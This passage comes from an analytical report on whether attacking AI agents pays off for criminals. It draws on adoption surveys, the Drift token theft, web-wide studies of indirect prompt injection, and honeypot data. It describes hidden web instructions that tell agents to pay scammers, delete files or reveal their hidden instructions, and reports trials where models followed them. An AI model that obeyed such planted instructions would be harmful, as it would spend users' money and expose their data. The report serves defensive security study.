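Some attackers have already moved to easier methods. At the end of 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described a Russian state-sponsored campaign against critical infrastructure in which the attackers exploited fewer software flaws than before and mainly entered through network devices that customers seemed to have set up badly. The group chose this easier method even though state-sponsored attackers have the resources to develop difficult ones.

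Criminals are also changing how they deceive people. Sophos cites figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response team, in which voice phishing accounted for 11% of initial infections and email phishing for 6%. Sophos has seen criminals advertise AI voice bots for such calls, so AI lowers the cost of voice phishing as well as of exploiting software flaws.

However, attackers already exploit AI products, even though conventional systems still offer openings. VulnCheck logged 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, of which 28, or about 6%, were in AI systems and a third were in website management software. Attackers who broke into one popular tool for building AI agents stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners, much as they would on any other server.

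## Who uses AI agents, and how does that affect what an agent is worth to an attacker?

The threshold formula depends partly on how many organisations run an agent that an attacker could reach and how much a successful attack on one brings in. Surveys give some idea of the first number, but few cover agents, and their estimates of how many businesses use AI at all differ. Nobody publishes the second number, so we have to estimate it from what agents can read, do and unlock.

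### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of employers every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) collects the results. The share of businesses that reported using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026.

This survey's figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable with later ones, because that month the Bureau widened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share of companies with at least 250 employees that answered yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. Much of that increase probably came from the new wording. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question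 again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, but the results hardly changed.

Official figures for Europe are similar but vary widely by country. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Some countries have since published much higher figures for 2026. In Germany, the share rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, it rose by 17 percentage points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

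Other sources give much higher numbers. Ramp (2026), which provides company cards and bill payment, looks at what more than 85,000 American businesses buy. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of them paid for AI in October. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, puts the figure at nearly nine in ten.

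| Source | Who is in the sample | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US employers | Any use in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Eurostat, from The Brussels Times | EU businesses with at least ten employees | Any use of AI technologies | 20% (2025) |
| Kharazian | US customers of Ramp | A payment for AI during the month | 57% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | An executive reports active use | 69% |
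| Tinkoff and colleagues | Survey respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

Benaich (2026) writes in *AI adoption in 2026* that these sources cover different populations and periods and use different definitions, so a gap between their figures doesn't mean that one is wrong. Ramp acknowledges in its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) that its customers are more "tech-forward" than typical businesses. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, though such organisations are very rare.

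Payment data also misses some AI use and counts some that never happens. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. But a company may also pay for a subscription that its staff never use.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from whether a source counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found in a special Census survey that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* cites another survey in which 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. According to TechInformed, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but account for 56.2% of employment.

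An attacker who attacks companies indiscriminately will mostly hit small ones, so the count of firms is the better guide to what that attacker will find. A ransomware gang that picks large companies will find AI much more often.

### From using AI to running agents

Most of this use doesn't involve agents. Bonney and colleagues found that workers mainly used AI to write, analyse documents and search for information, and that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. In Ireland, 20.2% of enterprises used AI in 2025, but the statistics office, the CSO, found that only 6.2% used it to automate workflows or help make decisions. Even that category includes a lot of software that couldn't act on its own.

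McKinsey asked about agents directly, defining them as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was "scaling" agents, meaning it had gone beyond experiments and pilots in at least one function. That share was up from 27% the year before, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Agents are rarer within any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) gives McKinsey's figures as 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management and 3% for manufacturing.

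A rough guess from these figures is that about 8% of US employers are scaling agents. Across McKinsey's whole sample, about 28% of organisations were scaling agents and nearly 90% used AI, so about a third of AI users were scaling agents. Applying that ratio to the 25% of US employers that use AI gives about 8%. The true share could be lower, because McKinsey's respondents work for unusually advanced companies. The share running agents at all could also be higher, because this estimate leaves out pilot projects, whose agents can also hold real credentials.

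With the success rates used earlier (20% for conventional attacks and 8% for attacks on agents) and an adoption rate of 8%, a successful attack on an agent has to be worth about 31 times as much as a successful conventional one for the two to have the same expected return. At the 40% adoption rate McKinsey found in large organisations, it has to be worth about six times as much.

Few agents seem to run without an employee nearby. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) breaks down businesses' token use by day of the week. If most of the use came from agents working around the clock, Sunday's share would be close to one seventh, or 14.3%. It was 9.8% at the end of 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Even if all Sunday use came from agents that run evenly all week, those agents would account for only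 44% of total use (6.3 divided by 14.3). The real share is probably far lower, since some people work on Sundays.

Agents that employees start during office hours can still be worth attacking. A developer may ask a coding agent to fix a bug and then go into a meeting, leaving the agent to read a stranger's bug report while nobody is watching. The weekly pattern suggests that fully automatic companies are rare, but it is weak evidence of how closely people supervise their agents.

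Companies may also have agents they don't know about. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reached AI services through accounts their employer didn't provide. These figures cover all AI services, including plain chatbots. But if an employee connects a personal agent to a work mailbox, the company's security team may have no record of it, and a survey of the company's managers would then miss it too.

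### Are agents concentrated in technology firms and startups?

Technology firms lead on every measure, by varying margins. The table compares Census figures for May 2026, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and Kent Applied, with Ramp's figures for the share of businesses that paid for AI in September. The information sector includes software and publishing.

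| Sector | Used AI (Census) | Paid for AI (Ramp) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 79.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 73.7% |
| Health care | 20.2% | 42.5% |
| Retail | About 14% | 49.9% |
| All businesses | 19.8% | 55.9% |

According to the Census count, information businesses are about twice as likely as the average business to use AI. Most businesses that use AI are still outside the technology sector, because technology firms are a small share of all businesses. For example, if one business in 20 were a technology firm, and 40% of technology firms and 19% of other businesses used AI, technology firms would make up only a tenth of the businesses using it.

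Company size makes a similar difference. According to Willison, in the surveys up to early October 2026, 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Companies with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use it than those with five to nine.

Startups stand out more clearly. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that 80% of businesses backed by venture capital paid for AI in March 2026, compared with 64% of those owned by private equity and 45% of everyone else. This held in every industry, and even venture-backed construction firms reached 77%. Young firms without such investors may also be quick to adopt. Among the small businesses that JPMorganChase studied, those founded in 2025 took six months to reach 10% adoption, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years. (Good AI services did not exist for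 most of those six years, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of a firm's age.)

The concentration is strongest in spending. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The top 1% spend a median of about $10,200 per employee per month, while the median firm that pays for AI spends $16.32. TechInformed (2026) reports that venture-backed businesses spend a median of $76 per employee and private-equity-backed ones $7.

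Spending is a better indicator of agent use than adoption is, because an agent working through a long task uses far more tokens than a person asking a few questions. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Similarly, about 31% of technology respondents in McKinsey's survey were scaling agents in software engineering, compared with 10% across all industries.

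However, spending exaggerates how concentrated agents are as targets, because one coding agent may use thousands of times as many tokens as one chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. Customer support's share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Support tends to need cheaper models, so that share could represent a large number of agents outside the technology industry.

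Heavy use of agents is concentrated in technology firms and startups, but companies with at least one agent are probably spread more widely. Large companies in every industry are using them, and in McKinsey's data, large organisations were nearly twice as likely as smaller ones to be scaling them.

### The parts of an agent's value

An agent can be worth something to a criminal in four ways:

- *Data* that the agent can read, such as source code, emails or customer records. A criminal can sell data or threaten to publish it. Source code has few buyers, but it sometimes contains passwords.
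- *Actions* that the agent can take, such as paying an invoice, issuing a refund or changing a program. These can bring in money directly, although a bank may reverse a payment and a shop can cancel a voucher.
- *Credentials* that the agent holds, such as cloud keys and access tokens. They are usually the easiest part to turn into money, because criminals already buy and sell them.
- *Customers* whom an attacker can reach through the agent's owner, for example by adding malicious code to a product that the customers install.

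If D, A, K and N are the amounts at stake in data, actions, credentials and customers, and each m is the fraction that the attacker can expect to turn into money, the value of a successful attack is:

V = m_D·D + m_A·A + m_K·K + m_N·N

The same money should be counted only once. If a stolen key is valuable only because it opens a customer database, its value should be counted under credentials or data, but not both.

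Credentials also include the key to the company's AI account, which is worth much more if the company uses AI heavily. At the spending levels above, a 50-employee company in the top 1% pays about $510,000 a month for AI, so a thief who added 1% to the bill would get $5,100 worth of AI a month and might go unnoticed. A median company of the same size pays about $816 a month, so even a small theft would stand out.

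The next table uses invented amounts to compare a coding agent at a small software supplier with a support chatbot at a large retailer. The supplier has 200 business customers, and an attacker who tampers with its software extorts $20,000 from each of 2% of them. That amount is close to the minimum return per ransomware victim estimated earlier from Verizon's data. The chatbot appears twice because its value to an attacker depends almost entirely on which data the retailer lets it access.

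| Part of the value | Coding agent at a small supplier | Chatbot that sees one shopper's orders | Chatbot that can read the whole customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | $20,000 × 10% = $2,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 × 10% = $100,000 |
| Actions | Counted under customers | $6,000 × 50% = $3,000 | $6,000 × 50% = $3,000 |
| Credentials | $5,000 × 60% = $3,000 | $0 | Counted under data |
| Owner's customers | 200 × 2% × $20,000 = $80,000 | $0 | Counted under data |
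| Total | $85,000 | $3,000 | $103,000 |

Nearly all of the coding agent's value to an attacker comes from the supplier's customers. If a person has to approve every release and catches nine out of ten malicious changes, that part of the value falls from $80,000 to $8,000, and the total falls to $13,000. The retailer is a far bigger company, but its chatbot is almost worthless to a criminal unless someone has given it broad access. A retailer might give it that access because connecting the chatbot to the whole database is simpler than building a separate check for each shopper.

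If a conventional attack brings in $20,000, the coding agent is worth 4.25 times as much and the chatbot with broad access 5.15 times as much. An attacker choosing businesses at random would need 31 times as much, but one who can identify suitable companies in advance needs far less. With the same success rates as before, attacking coding agents pays if at least 59% of the chosen companies have such an agent.

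However, most of the $85,000 comes from the supplier's position, which makes the whole company a better target, not just its agent. An attacker who steals a developer's password may be able to change the same program and reach the same 200 customers. If so, a conventional attack on the supplier is worth about as much as an attack on its agent, and the attacker will choose whichever is more likely to work. The agent is a better target than the company's other systems only if it is easier to manipulate than a developer is to deceive, or if it has more access than any one employee.

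The second condition may be common. McKinsey's *Securing the agentic enterprise* gives the example of a finance agent authorized to reconcile accounts and produce quarterly reports. If someone feeds it manipulated inputs, it could open restricted forecasts, override approvals or send confidential information outside the company. In many companies those powers would belong to several people, each of whom might notice something odd.

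### Is a startup with agents a good target?

When heavy users of agents are few, an attacker who picks companies at random will rarely find one. But if those users are concentrated among startups, a targeted attacker can look for them there. Startups announce their funding, advertise for AI engineers and often publish some of their code. Funding alone is a weak sign that a company uses AI, since a venture-backed company is less than twice as likely as an ordinary one to pay for it. Funding is a better sign of heavy use, and it could be very informative when combined with an agent's files in a public repository.

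Attackers can also reach companies through their technology suppliers. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up 60% from the previous year, which implies an earlier figure of about 30%. The share was highest in retail (68%) and manufacturing (61%), and much lower in finance (34%) and health care (32%). A retailer that runs no agents may therefore still suffer from an attack on a supplier that does.

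The 48% figure is good evidence that a supplier can be worth a lot to an attacker, but much weaker evidence of how often attackers go after suppliers. Verizon counts breaches at victims, so if criminals break into one supplier and steal data from 100 of its customers, that could produce 100 breaches involving a third party. Verizon's discussion also covers suppliers of both software and services, so the figure is much broader than deliberate attempts to enter one company through another.

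Startups may be poorly defended, since a young company may have nobody whose job is security and may give an agent wide access to save time. There is little direct evidence about startups that use agents, but Verizon has data on how suppliers secure their cloud accounts. Only 23% of these suppliers had completely fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication. Where scans found weak passwords or excessive permissions, half of the cases took almost eight months to resolve. The suppliers vary in size and age, so startups could be better or worse.

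On the other hand, a startup usually has less money to pay a ransom and fewer stored records than an old company. It may be able to rebuild its systems from code within a day, so a criminal who encrypts them would have little leverage. Some startups also have no old servers to maintain and employ engineers who understand their agents far better than a bank's staff would. But a small company that has just raised $50 million has cash and a strong wish to avoid bad publicity.

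Small size doesn't generally seem to deter criminals. Small and medium-sized businesses suffered 7,152 of the breaches in Verizon's data, nearly a third of the total, and all of the attackers had financial motives. Most businesses are small, so this count is weak evidence of the risk to any one of them. The information sector, which uses AI most, had 1,099 breaches, about 5% of the total, while manufacturing had 2,713. Differences in reporting and in Verizon's sources affect these counts, but the counts give no sign that attackers in 2025 were concentrating on the information sector.

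I expect startups that supply software to other companies to be worth a targeted attack, and startups with few customers and little data to be worth no more to an attacker than any other small business. Having an agent makes the first group somewhat more exposed but does little to make the second group attractive.

### How one method can work on many firms

Companies often build their agents from the same parts, and the most widely shared part is the model. In late October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together received about 96% of spending among businesses that use Ramp's tool for tracking token costs. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* estimates that at most 3.6% of businesses on its platform use open-source models. If an attacker finds wording that reliably misleads one popular model, it might work on agents at thousands of companies.

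A shared model is less useful to attackers than this suggests, because companies differ in what they connect it to and what they let it do without approval. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of companies with agents use the same model, that 5% of those have connected it to payments, and that 10% of those allow payments without a person's approval. Wording that makes the model request a payment would then result in a payment at only one in 500 companies with agents. The model's provider could also block the wording for all its customers.

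Frameworks, the ready-made code that developers use to build agents, are more like conventional software. A flaw in a framework gives an attacker the same opening at every company that has installed the affected version, and each company has to install the fix itself. In the LiteLLM compromise, for example, one corrupted package could collect keys from every machine that installed it.

*Connectors*, which link an agent to services such as a mailbox or a customer database, create a different risk. A connector needs an access token for each customer's account so that it can work without asking for a password each time. If one company runs the connector for everybody, it holds the tokens for all of its customers. An attacker who breaks into that company can reach every customer's account without needing an attack that works on each customer's agent.

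Coding agents may be reducing how much software companies have in common. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Attackers who target many companies at once gain less from a flaw in software that only one company uses. However, companies that build their own software this way come to depend on the same few coding agents, and their programs may be tested less than commercial products.

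### The theft of Drift's access tokens

In August 2025, intruders used this kind of access, held by a chat agent called Drift, to take data from hundreds of companies. Drift, sold by the software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on a business's website and passes promising ones to the sales team. To do that, it connects to the business's customer records, which many companies keep with Salesforce, a large provider of customer databases. Drift used access tokens to reach those records without a password.

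Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and published the findings. The intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store code, between March and June 2025. They downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user. They then reached Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

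Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that, from 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. They searched that data for further credentials, including passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's analysts judged that collecting credentials was the main aim. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The intruders also used tokens from Drift's email connector to read messages in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

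Cloudflare, an Internet infrastructure company that used Drift, reported that the intruders copied the text of its customer support cases. These held customers' contact details and requests for help, and some customers had pasted in logs, passwords or keys. Cloudflare searched the same data and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

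By the classification used in this report, the theft was an attack on the software and accounts around an AI system. The intruders did not need to manipulate the AI, and none of these accounts of the theft describes hidden instructions or a chatbot being talked into revealing something. The same theft could have happened to a chat tool with no language model in it. It is good evidence that agents' credentials are valuable, but it provides no evidence that criminals have found a profitable use for prompt injection.

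The chat agent still mattered because of the access it needed. A simple website form could send a visitor's details to the sales team without permission to read any data. An agent that recognises returning customers and updates their records needs much more access, and companies let Drift read data that it hardly needed for its conversations with visitors. In the terms of the table above, Drift was a chatbot with broad access, installed at hundreds of businesses.

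Attacking the supplier was also much cheaper per victim. If breaking into Salesloft cost 50 times as much as breaking into a single customer, then with 700 victims, the cost per victim was about a fourteenth of what it would have been to attack them one by one. The intruders' earnings are unknown. Stolen support cases are hard to sell, which may be why the intruders looked for keys.

Customers could limit the damage even though the weakness was at their supplier. Okta, which provides login services, reported that someone tried to access its Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. A restriction like this works whether an attacker steals an agent's token or an ordinary program's.

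### When agents reach banks, hospitals and governments

Agents are likely to become much more common outside technology firms. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that businesses' plans to adopt AI were a good guide to what they did in the first half of 2025. Security buyers in another McKinsey survey expect the adoption of agents to double within three years. If the share of US employers running agents rises from 8% to 16%, an attacker who picks companies at random would need an attack on an agent to be worth about 16 times as much as a conventional one, down from 31 times. Attackers would also have less need to search for signs that a company uses agents.

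An agent's worth to an attacker will depend on how much authority it gets. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized European companies used AI or related management software, but only 2% fully automated decisions. An agent that drafts a decision for a person to approve is worth less to an attacker than one that carries out the decision itself, provided the person reads the draft.

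Banks already use AI more than most businesses do, and 98% of the breaches in their sector were financially motivated. Because banks can reverse suspicious payments, I expect criminals to get more from a bank's agent that handles customer records or approves small loans than from one that moves large sums.

The share of health care businesses using AI has risen from 18.1% to about 25% in a year, according to the Census, and nursing homes use it about half as often as doctors' offices and clinics do. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents from health care providers and insurers said their organisation had used coding agents to build software instead of buying it. That is almost the same share as in technology, but only 47 people from the sector answered. Hospitals hold sensitive records and can't stay offline for long, so extortion already works well against them. An agent that can read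 every patient's file would make the data easier to steal, but an attacker can demand the same ransom after getting in through an old server.

Espionage was a motive in 33% of breaches in public administration, compared with 3% in finance and 2% in health care. Agents are still rare in government, but a spy may find it worthwhile to attack even one that can search a ministry's files.

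## What attacks on AI systems have been observed?

Attackers have often tried to manipulate AI agents, but most of the attempts on record are pranks, experiments or efforts to keep AI systems away from a website. The more serious incidents mostly involve the servers and accounts around the models, as in the theft of Drift's tokens. The evidence comes from public web pages, decoy servers and the customers of security companies. Nearly all of it records attempts, and very little shows whether anyone lost money.

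### Two searches of the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google first searched for typical phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to classify whether the text belonged to the page or seemed out of place, and people checked the remaining matches. Google needed these filters because most of the early matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

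Most of the genuine instructions were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep agents away. One website tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and some told the agent to delete every file on the user's machine. These were simple, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. Google did not find significant numbers of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, so criminals had apparently not used that research on a large scale.

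Google reports that the number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Google expects further growth, for reasons that fit Herley's profit condition. Prompt injection used to be difficult, and an AI system that obeyed the attacker often couldn't carry out the action reliably. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can cut costs by automating their work with their own agents. But more capable models may be better at recognising hidden instructions, which would reduce attackers' gains.

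Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the counts that Google leaves out. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 copy, which came to 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found more with two search engines for Internet-connected devices, which brought the total to about 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages. (Dividing the larger total by 1.2 billion would exaggerate how common they are, because the extra examples came from outside that sample.)

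The two studies are not fully independent, because both rely on Common Crawl and on lists of known phrases. Both miss most social media, pages behind a login and instructions with unusual wording. They also miss instructions that a website shows only to AI agents, which is how a careful criminal might hide them. The small number of serious attempts they found is therefore better evidence about amateurs than about skilled attackers.

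### Who writes the instructions, and why?

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by apparent purpose. Some have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
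| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Of more than 15,000 instructions, only 13 were meant to steal data. Nine of those were requests for the model's own hidden instructions, and four were requests for other secrets. Another 157 instructions were meant to make the system run a command, such as one that deletes a database.

Most of the instructions seem to come from website owners who want AI systems to leave their pages alone. In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote about 81% of them, while visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%. Many operators used the same wording, and 54 templates cover 95% of the instructions.

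The instructions also tend to stay in place. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages and found that about two-thirds already contained an instruction a year earlier. This persistence looks more like a site's standing policy than a criminal campaign. The finding can't show whether the practice is growing, because the researchers checked older copies only of pages that still had an instruction in October 2025.

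### How often do models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions work by choosing 100 of them at random and asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, the page's code, the server's full response and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. In 81 of the 5,200 trials (1.6%), the model followed the hidden instruction instead of summarising the page.

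Small models reading plain text obeyed the hidden instructions most often, in 8% of trials, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for other models reading plain text. Plain text is riskier because it lacks the code that shows a passage was hidden from human readers. Models obeyed much less often when they received the full server response, partly because about a quarter of those trials ended in an error, mostly from pages that were too long for the model.

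The closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT, pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, compared with 5% for small models. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction but followed it anyway.

These trials are only loosely related to attacks on agents. The models had no tools, so they couldn't have paid anyone or deleted anything, and many of the instructions only asked for nonsense. A real agent might have additional safeguards, but an attacker who wants money would write better instructions than a website owner who wants to annoy a crawler.

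### Pages that ask agents for money

Some websites do tell AI agents to spend money. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases. One page tells agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another tells them to buy running shoes. Others are less serious, such as a personal website that tells AI systems to print "cabbage" five million times.

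Among the injections in Unit 42's data, the most common aims were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 rates severity by what the injection's author intended, so a crude order to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would follow it.

The case that looks most like organised crime is an advertisement for "military" glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page had a fake discount and fake customer comments, and its code contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working against a real advertising system.

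The scammer is in much the same position as the job applicant who hides text in a CV. An advertising platform will send the page to its own AI reviewer. The attack can work even if the reviewer has no access to money, because the scammer plans to take money from the people who see the advertisement. The attempt is worthwhile if a few platforms screen advertisements with AI, even if hardly any other business uses agents.

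Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes a payment scam aimed at agents. An attacker built a fake documentation page for software that programmers might look for and filled it with keywords to raise its search ranking. The attacker used hidden text to tell agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. An agent that paid in cryptocurrency would receive a fake licence key. Zscaler linked the page to ten code repositories that led to similar websites.

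Zscaler did not find a victim. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless states that the campaigns caused financial losses. It is an entry in a public database of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. Anyone who counts incidents from such entries will overestimate the confirmed harm.

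The payments may be small on purpose. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker of Zscaler said that sums of $1 to $5 may avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. At $3 each, an attacker would need about 7,200 payments to earn the $21,700 that a ransomware gang was estimated to make from an average victim.

The page also showed the payment request to human visitors, so the attacker could target people and agents at once. Adding hidden text to an existing scam takes almost no extra work. The adoption threshold assumes that attackers must pick one target or the other, so it is a poor guide to this kind of attack. Crude attempts can appear long before agents are worth attacking separately.

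Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse the web and make payments, running it with 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. It had no spending limit, and no person had to approve its payments. None of the four models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which together receive nearly all the AI spending that Ramp tracks by token.

The next table shows how much the adoption threshold varies across these success rates. As in the earlier example, we assume that 20% of conventional attacks succeed and that a successful attack on an agent is worth ten times as much as a successful conventional attack.

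| Source of the success rate | Success rate | Adoption threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues, all trials | 1.6% | None |
| Khodayari and colleagues, all models on plain text | 3.9% | 51% |
| Khodayari and colleagues, small models on plain text | 8% | 25% |
| Zscaler, share of models that paid | 15% | 13% |
| Attackers who adapt to the defence, in experiments cited by Chhabra and colleagues | About 50% | 4% |

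These rates come from very different tests, so the table gives a range rather than a single estimate. It suggests that the attacker's skill matters at least as much as the number of agents. With the instructions now common on the web, attacking agents separately would not be profitable at any level of adoption. For a criminal who could match the results of the best experiments, it would be profitable if only one organisation in 25 had a suitable agent.

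Zscaler's other example is a fake version of DeBank, a website that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden text instructing AI systems to recommend it as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted it as official when they could compare it with the real site. Without that comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted it in one of the tests. The likely victim is a person who asks an assistant for DeBank's address and then logs in to the fake site.

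Reports like these overlap, so we can't add their cases together. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found instructions for a complete PayPal payment. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists the websites from Forcepoint's report, and one of them is among the sites behind the $5,000 request that Unit 42 reported. Zscaler's list of scam pages includes the site that sells running shoes. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools, but neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

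### Suspicious prompts inside companies

Web searches show what attackers have published, but not whether agents read it. Security companies that monitor their customers' prompts can get better evidence of whether agents do.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* finds that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. The report concludes that indirect prompt injection is probably increasing, because instructions that arrive through documents or agents tend to be longer than those a person types.

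Length is weak evidence of where a prompt came from. Harmless prompts also get longer as companies give models whole documents to read, and someone who attacks a model directly can paste in a long text. Some detections could also be false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200 would account for half of the 1% by itself, and a request to summarise an article about prompt injection might trigger it. The detections also don't show whether the model followed the instructions. They justify a closer look at that spring, but they don't establish that criminals sent five times as many attacks.

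### Stolen AI access for sale

Decoy servers, or *honeypots*, show attackers' interests more clearly, because ordinary users have no reason to connect to them. GreyNoise, a company that monitors Internet scanning, set up decoys that looked like Ollama, a program people use to run AI models on their own servers. The decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

The session count is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because two Internet addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, in 11 days. They sent harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to find out which of more than 73 models would answer. GreyNoise believes that a professional group was looking for badly configured servers that would let it use commercial models at someone else's expense. Neither this campaign nor a second one tried to mislead an agent. The second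 tried to make the servers connect to outside addresses, and GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind it.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a criminal business that sells stolen access to AI systems. They discovered it through decoys run by the security company Pillar. Automated scanners find AI servers that don't require a login. Within a few hours, other machines test which models the servers offer and how well they respond. A marketplace then sells access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, and takes payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

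The victims are the owners of the unprotected servers, who pay for all usage by the marketplace's customers. A hijacked service can also leak data from earlier conversations. The criminals targeted the AI service itself and did not need prompt injection to gain access.

The marketplace's discounts are rare evidence of what stolen AI access is worth. Buyers pay 40% to 60% of the normal price, so the 60% resale value in the earlier example of a coding agent's credentials was at the top of the range. The discounts don't show how much the marketplace sells.

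Cohen and Fogel's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions. GreyNoise probably saw some of the same activity, because the block of addresses that Cohen and Fogel link to the marketplace includes one of the two scanners GreyNoise saw. By late January, most of the traffic on the decoys came from a separate campaign looking for *MCP servers*, which connect AI models to tools such as databases and file systems. A criminal who finds one may also get into the company's other systems.

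### Attacks on AI gateways and frameworks

Wiz, a cloud security company, ran decoys for LiteLLM and several frameworks for building agents. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, which Wiz published in August 2026, shows what criminals do after they break into this kind of software.

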